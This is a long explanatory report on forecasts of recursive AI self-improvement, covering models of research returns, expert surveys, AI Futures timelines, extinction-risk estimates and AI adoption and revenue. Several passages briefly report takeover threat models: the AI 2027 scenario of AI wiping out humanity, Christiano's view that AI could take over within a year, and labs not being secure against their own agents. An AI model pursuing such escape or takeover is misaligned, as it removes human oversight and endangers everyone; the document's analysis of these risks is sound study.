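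To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran his model many times with different plausible values. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He estimates that AI is probably becoming capable of new research tasks fast enough to support one, but that gains in efficiency are borderline. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The 49% figure depends on the model and the ranges he chose for its inputs, so it is better read as a sign of how inconclusive the data are than as a forecast.

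### Diminishing returns and the comparison with mathematics

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, is more confident that an explosion is not close. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and even narrow superintelligence in fields where a computer can check the answers. But he argues that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and that further progress will take exponentially more computation and money. He doubts that AI will improve itself all the way to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

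Naam also uses OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row, without anyone correcting its mistakes, only 22% of the time, and a research project lasting weeks contains far more than ten. Naam adds that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them fully autonomously.

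These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon work without supervision. They are a weaker reason to doubt that AI progress will accelerate, since METR found progress at Anthropic doubling mainly because AI assists people. In September, Naam could still say that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. METR's report has since made that claim hard to maintain for Anthropic, but his argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on it.

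The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026, he says, one had solved a million-dollar problem in 88 hours. He thinks that AI research also requires great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that it too produces results a computer can check, so models can practise it thousands of times. Once AI is as good as the best human researchers, he estimates, each automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, mostly by working at ten times human speed and partly by working around the clock. Automated researchers could also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for the next models.

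Patel and Naam could both be largely right, because Patel's argument is about the supply of labour and Naam's is about what more labour can achieve. If labour and computation matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, 50 times the labour makes research about seven times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour less than doubles the speed.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest in how much computation it takes to check a result. A computer can check a proof without training a model, but testing a new training method requires training one. A method that helps a small model also may not help a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If many new algorithms only help at large scale, automated researchers would need ever larger experiments to find them, and progress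 would eventually stall without more computation.

Even if Patel is right that AI will find many easy improvements, they may run out. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can only improve one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, training is about twice as efficient, and improving the process further barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, than with designing new kinds of model. The experiments with AI researchers described earlier fit this pattern, since agents did well when they had a score to raise and badly when they had to decide what was worth finding.

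Data could run short as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and programming and keep only those whose answers check out. In fields without such checks, models still depend on human data or real-world experience. Transformer suggests that overcoming this would probably take a new approach that lets AI learn much more from each example. A sufficiently good automated researcher might find one, but the self-improvement loop would first have to produce that researcher through progress in mathematics and code.

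This is also why an explosion might remain confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and an explosion requires only the narrow ones to feed back into AI research. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that METR's acceleration is real, argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) that even large, accelerating gains in mathematics and coding need not change society much in the near term. He suspects that intelligence consists mostly of having learned many particular things. If he is right, AI that is superhuman at research on algorithms would still have to learn medicine or management separately, and the research loop would do little to speed that up.

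### Measurements that would tell the models apart

Cunningham and colleagues published a list of data that AI companies could release without giving away their methods. Outsiders know little about the computation that went into models released since 2024, so they cannot tell how much of recent progress came from better algorithms. Data on models of several sizes would narrow the estimates of λ/β, the quantity for which Tadepalli's simulations suggest better data would help most. It would also show whether new algorithms mainly benefit the largest models.

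The best way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computation. That is expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If they expected little extra progress from either alone but much from both, computation would be a serious bottleneck. METR's trials give reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, so the company would need to check the answers against at least one real experiment.

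A company could test the 15% threshold by randomly assigning its researchers an older or a newer model and comparing how much they achieve. The two models would have to be several ECI points apart, because the confidence interval in METR's first trial was 37 percentage points wide, far too wide to detect the effect of a single ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, so companies would also have to disclose this.

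Anthropic's next models offer a partial test in the meantime. If the acceleration sustains itself, the company's progress should keep speeding up while its computation grows no faster than before. If AI has brought a single lasting increase in the pace, progress should continue at about twice the old rate. If AI has mainly found the easy improvements, progress should slow down again. The test works only if Anthropic reports how its computation is growing, because buying more chips could hide a slowdown.

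## Expert surveys and forecasts

Governments and companies have to plan before anyone knows whether the acceleration will sustain itself, and many use forecasts. Published median dates for AI that can do most human work range from 2027 to 2098. Much of this spread arises because forecasters answer different questions, though they also disagree about AI.

### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on that round. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers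 from April and May. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, and its July 2026 list of AGI questions shows the median forecasts.

The AI Futures Project is a small group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and may later wipe out humanity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the group's August forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

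Company leaders tend to announce goals and expectations. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

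| Source and date | Respondents | Milestone | Median, unless marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| FRI, April–May 2026 | AI experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
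| FRI, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, August 2026 | Three authors | Automated coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | The authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
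| AI Futures, November 2026 | The authors | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) |
| Anthropic | The company | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 (prediction) |

FRI's dates are not directly comparable with the others because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panelist gives that an 80% chance, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%.

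### What has to happen by each date

Metaculus defines "weakly general AI" as a single system that passes a simple Turing test, solves a set of language puzzles, does well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learns an old video game. This is a modest milestone, because a system could do all four without being able to hold a job. An automated coder is far more useful but may be much narrower. AI Futures says it exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. FRI's milestone covers law, management, teaching and every other mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in any one of them is enough to delay it. One person could expect weakly general AI in 2028, an automated coder in 2029 and FRI's milestone in 2050 without contradiction.

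Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. AI Impacts asks when machines will do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. That milestone is harder than FRI's, yet its median date is eight years earlier. AI Futures and FRI's experts also disagree about timing, even though both describe AI that outperforms excellent professionals across nearly all intellectual work. AI Futures thinks such AI may well exist before 2028.

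Few of these forecasts concern superintelligence itself. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of matching them at every task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts superintelligence directly. Its representative date was July 2034, three years after its date for an automated coder, according to 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The group's 35–65% estimate concerns AI that beats top experts by a small margin, which would only be at the threshold of superintelligence.

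### Wording, selection and interests

The 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the answers differ so much. Perhaps people think of test questions when asked about "every task" and of surgeons and priests when asked about "every occupation". AI Impacts also varies the form of the question, asking some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such changes in framing can substantially change the results.

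AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. People who choose AI as a career may be unusually optimistic about it, which could make their forecast dates too early. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff see newer models, but they also work among colleagues who expect such growth.

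Forecasting contests have their own selection problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest whose organizers recruited the 421 participants mainly on X and through a newsletter. The participants tended to be early in their careers, expect AGI fairly soon and see a high risk of catastrophe.

Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from an exciting forecast. On 28 October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors he expected self-improvement to speed up Google's AI work further over the next 12 months. Two weeks earlier, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill" (both quoted in therandomarchivist's *2027*). Neither gave a date for superintelligence. But leaders who want to attract investors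 do not always benefit from bold statements. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September, said executives choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

### How AI Futures turns trends into a date

In August AI Futures estimated the arrival of an automated coder in three ways. The oldest method extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much this method depends on judgment. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the estimated date about six months earlier.

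Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of one hour at 80% success. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 11 doublings, which at four months each would last until October 2029. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, so his forecast also depended on the trend steepening. The group admits that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u₀ is the uplift today, its simple version assumes that

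u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/T)

where t is the time from now and T is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo chose a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

The starting value matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same doubling time and the same target.

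| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second developer trial | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of that trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR's values are probably too low, for the reasons given earlier, and the staff survey's are probably too high. The two leave a range of two and a half years. The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months.

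The third method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, and the group extends that relationship until revenue reaches a level it associates with an automated coder. Because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers, the group assumes that growth will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

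Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which makes him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Different people also get very different results from the same model. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Eli Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

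### AI 2027 against events

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the authors' shared median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been inconvenient. The most likely year can come before the median, as it does for someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance and each later year less.

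In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, 12 months of the scenario would take 16 months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group thought its chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate. It had also put Chinese developers about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months.

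Other predictions failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but apparently this did not happen. The scenario's leading company is secure against major criminal groups and its own disgruntled employees, but the authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are, since neither is yet secure against its own agents. Their largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would receive.

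After METR's report, the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The August grade combined many measures and this estimate concerns only one, so the two don't contradict each other. The new estimate also depends on METR's very uncertain figure for how much AI contributed to the acceleration. The group was grading its own work both times, although it published its misses too.

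### Revisions after METR's report

AI Futures calculated from METR's figures that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this it means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

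The group again used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas, gives July or September 2027. Extending the uplift reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own measure of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. In the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The group published quickly and warned that the modeling may contain errors.

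Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, described earlier, is part of the same wave of forecasts.

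Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's result but has become less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research. It contains no evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. This is the step that people with late forecasts doubt most.

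Tadepalli also objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. In one model, experimental computation growing at twice its usual rate would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli finds such growth very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

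He also tests what the staff polls imply. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median answer was to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computation, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He calculates that this means AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. That figure understates AI's total benefit because GPT-5.2 is itself useful, but it is still far from sevenfold. Work at Anthropic may still have accelerated, but these objections weaken the case for giving AI most of the credit or using the acceleration to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

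### The record in both directions

In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. The same year, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Both predictions were badly wrong. They are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are little evidence about current systems, which already do much that Simon's generation only imagined.

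Recent surveys have erred in the other direction. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that do every task better than humans was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. New evidence should move an unbiased forecast later about as often as earlier, so three consecutive moves earlier suggest that researchers kept underestimating progress. FRI likewise concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. However, FRI's demanding version of AGI may not be getting closer as fast as benchmark scores are improving.

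Metaculus's forecasts moved decades earlier in the first half of the 2020s, but the median for its stricter question then moved later, from 2031 at the end of 2024, according to a review by 80,000 Hours, to October 2032 in July 2026. AI Futures has revised its forecasts more often. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. One reason for the July change was METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced developers. In December 2025, the group's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, but the group's forecasts moved earlier again during 2026.

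Frequent revision is to be expected from people who follow the evidence, but it also shows how much a single new result can move the date. A reader who took Lifland's median at face value would have made very different plans in November 2025 than a year later.

Skill at ordinary forecasting may not help much with questions about superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, FRI tested systems on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and they did significantly worse. Questions about superintelligence are often conditional, and forecasters have no record of similar events to start from.

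### Stated probabilities of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

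In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance above 10% over the same period. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gives no probability.

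The 10% estimates refer to different events. Hinton's is the chance that everyone dies within ten years. AI Impacts' figure has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but are powerless. In a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of harm within five years that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion, if nobody introduces more safeguards (NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*). A severe cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without threatening humanity.

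These numbers depend even more than the dates do on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a close variant of AI Impacts' question, and the median answer before the event was around 50%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60–80%, some respondents called the risk low, and others said nobody knows enough to give a figure (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

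A weather service can check a 10% chance of rain against how often it rained on many similar days. Extinction can happen only once, so a 10% chance of extinction expresses how likely one person thinks it is. Such estimates can still show that a person takes the danger seriously and how far new evidence has changed their mind. They are too imprecise for fine comparisons, and someone who answers 10% may mean little more than "unlikely, but far from negligible".

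Researchers can also believe AI poses an existential risk without it being their main concern. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

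### What researchers and the public want

Not all researchers who take the risk seriously want a slowdown. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may well have changed their minds over the past two years, but the two results do not measure the change precisely, because the second question combines slowing with stopping and concerns only the most capable models.

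Fear of AI is widespread in the United States. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% said AI was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning, so these answers cannot be converted into a probability like the researchers' 10%.

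The public's fear does not seem to come from expecting faster progress than experts do. On FRI's questions, the public predicted less progress than the experts 71% of the time. The median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

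NDTV cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans supported regulating AI or slowing its development. That figure includes people who want safety rules but no change of pace. In the same poll, 65% said American companies should pace development even if China does not agree to do the same, which is more relevant to a slowdown. However, respondents give up nothing by expressing support in a poll, and many of the same people value the technology. In the YouGov survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

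## Adoption, productivity and the limits of supply

Most chatbot users find chatbots helpful, but a popular technology can take decades to change how much an economy produces. If AI follows that pattern, its economic effects could stay small for years even if the models improve quickly. AI laboratories may not need to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up, but they depend on it for funding.

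### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world profoundly, as electricity did, but gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate these with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build it into products, such as a code editor. Some people then start to make simple apps with it, and eventually society adapts, perhaps to a world in which everyone has highly personalized software. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernizing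 it.

Adoption of AI is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields it lags decades behind what the technology can do. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but this includes tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing over decisions to AI.

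Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing deployment with adoption. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

The thesis is about adoption, so a breakthrough or a disappointing model is only weak evidence about it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions about capabilities. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since matched or beaten the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and out-argued champion debaters. Neither prediction has clearly failed, partly because changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to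 act against their own interests, but both look weaker than they did in 2025.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved such self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that he was not losing sleep over the possibility. *At a glance* lists the pair's main essays, and those from 2026 include one arguing that AI will not replace software engineers and another on the failure of agents at open-ended research. All of this came before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly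 doubled.

### Laboratories as their own customers

An AI laboratory can automate its own research without persuading a hospital or a bank to change anything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that within a year or two, automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The people who invent the method, build the product and use it would all work for the same company, so most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would disappear. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

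This reply is persuasive for programming and for experiments with a clear score, where METR's evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up work inside Anthropic. But laboratories still face an outside limit, because they have to pay for chips with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. Adoption by ordinary businesses therefore affects how long the laboratories can keep growing, even if they don't need it to do their research.

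### Firms and young workers

US Census figures suggest that AI use is growing steadily but unspectacularly. The share of firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by mid-2031. However, this measure counts a bakery and a bank equally and does not show how heavily either uses AI.

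Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit from AI stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to reorganize before they profit from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Competition may also force companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, in which case AI could be useful without raising profits.

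The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among people at the start of their careers. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study at Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap does not extend to workers in general, as the update's title, which begins "No Widespread Displacement", indicates.

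AI could cause such a gap by doing the well-specified tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But many of the most exposed jobs are in technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Employers that need to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff, which hurts young people even if AI plays no part. Employers might also be leaving junior posts empty because they expect AI to fill them soon. Comparing young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm would rule out some of these explanations, but not the possibility that employers are holding posts open for AI. The gap is good evidence that something is wrong in the job market for beginners, and moderate evidence that AI is the cause.

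### Where the gains in coding go

Programming is the best place to look for AI's economic effects, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. At one firm, He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The number can double because developers get twice as much done or because they submit smaller changes.

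MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Much of the gain probably disappears between writing the code and releasing it. If writing code had been 36% of the work, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast but left everything else unchanged, releases would rise by 30%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing what breaks. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases could rise by only 56% unless some of the other work also sped up. This calculation is rough because it treats an increase in activity as an increase in speed.

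The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause. People have limited time to try new software, so a developer who releases more programs may just be competing harder for the same users. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of arms race in legal services and scientific research, where competitors use AI to produce more but society gains little. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not slowing the work down, because earlier technologies had already made those parts efficient.

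AI research loses some of its gains in the same way, since researchers still have to test code in experiments. But a laboratory can use the results of its experiments without anyone outside adopting them. The 30% rise in releases is therefore more relevant to the pace of AI progress than the flat downloads.

### What customers pay

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The published figures vary in quality. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in Anthropic's prospectus, but not a full audit of the quarterly ones. OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from leaks.

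| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | Loss of $3.0 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | Unaudited |
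| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion | Leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion | Leaked |

The annual figures are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and Anthropic's quarterly figures are from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figures come from documents described by Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its second-quarter revenue is calculated from the reported growth of roughly 50%. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its first quarter as a public company ends on 31 December, so its third-quarter accounts are still the latest. Its net losses are far larger, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter alone, but most of that amount is an accounting charge that grew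 because the company became more valuable.

These sums suggest that customers are doing more than trying out a new product. ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over 12 months, and that Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought in at least $100,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). But $100,000 is less than one engineer costs such a company in a year, so the figure shows wide rather than deep adoption.

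Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In the spring, Todd had asked whether the company would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's usual three- or fourfold. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, which is much closer to OpenAI's rate.

OpenAI has since done worse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target. That was roughly the same as in September, although Axios had reported nearly $70 billion then. The lower figure is more plausible, because a quarter with $10 billion of revenue works out at $40 billion a year.

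The Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2's sluggish debut, although GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two leading models on Epoch's index. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capable model and a useful product. It does not show that businesses have lost interest in AI, because OpenAI has been cutting prices while trying to catch up with Anthropic, and a customer who leaves one company may move to the other. Bloomberg also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

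### Money, chips and power

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's November revenue total about $118 billion when annualized. The four companies also earn money from their data centers in other ways, but the gap shows how much of the investment depends on future growth. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, mostly on computing.

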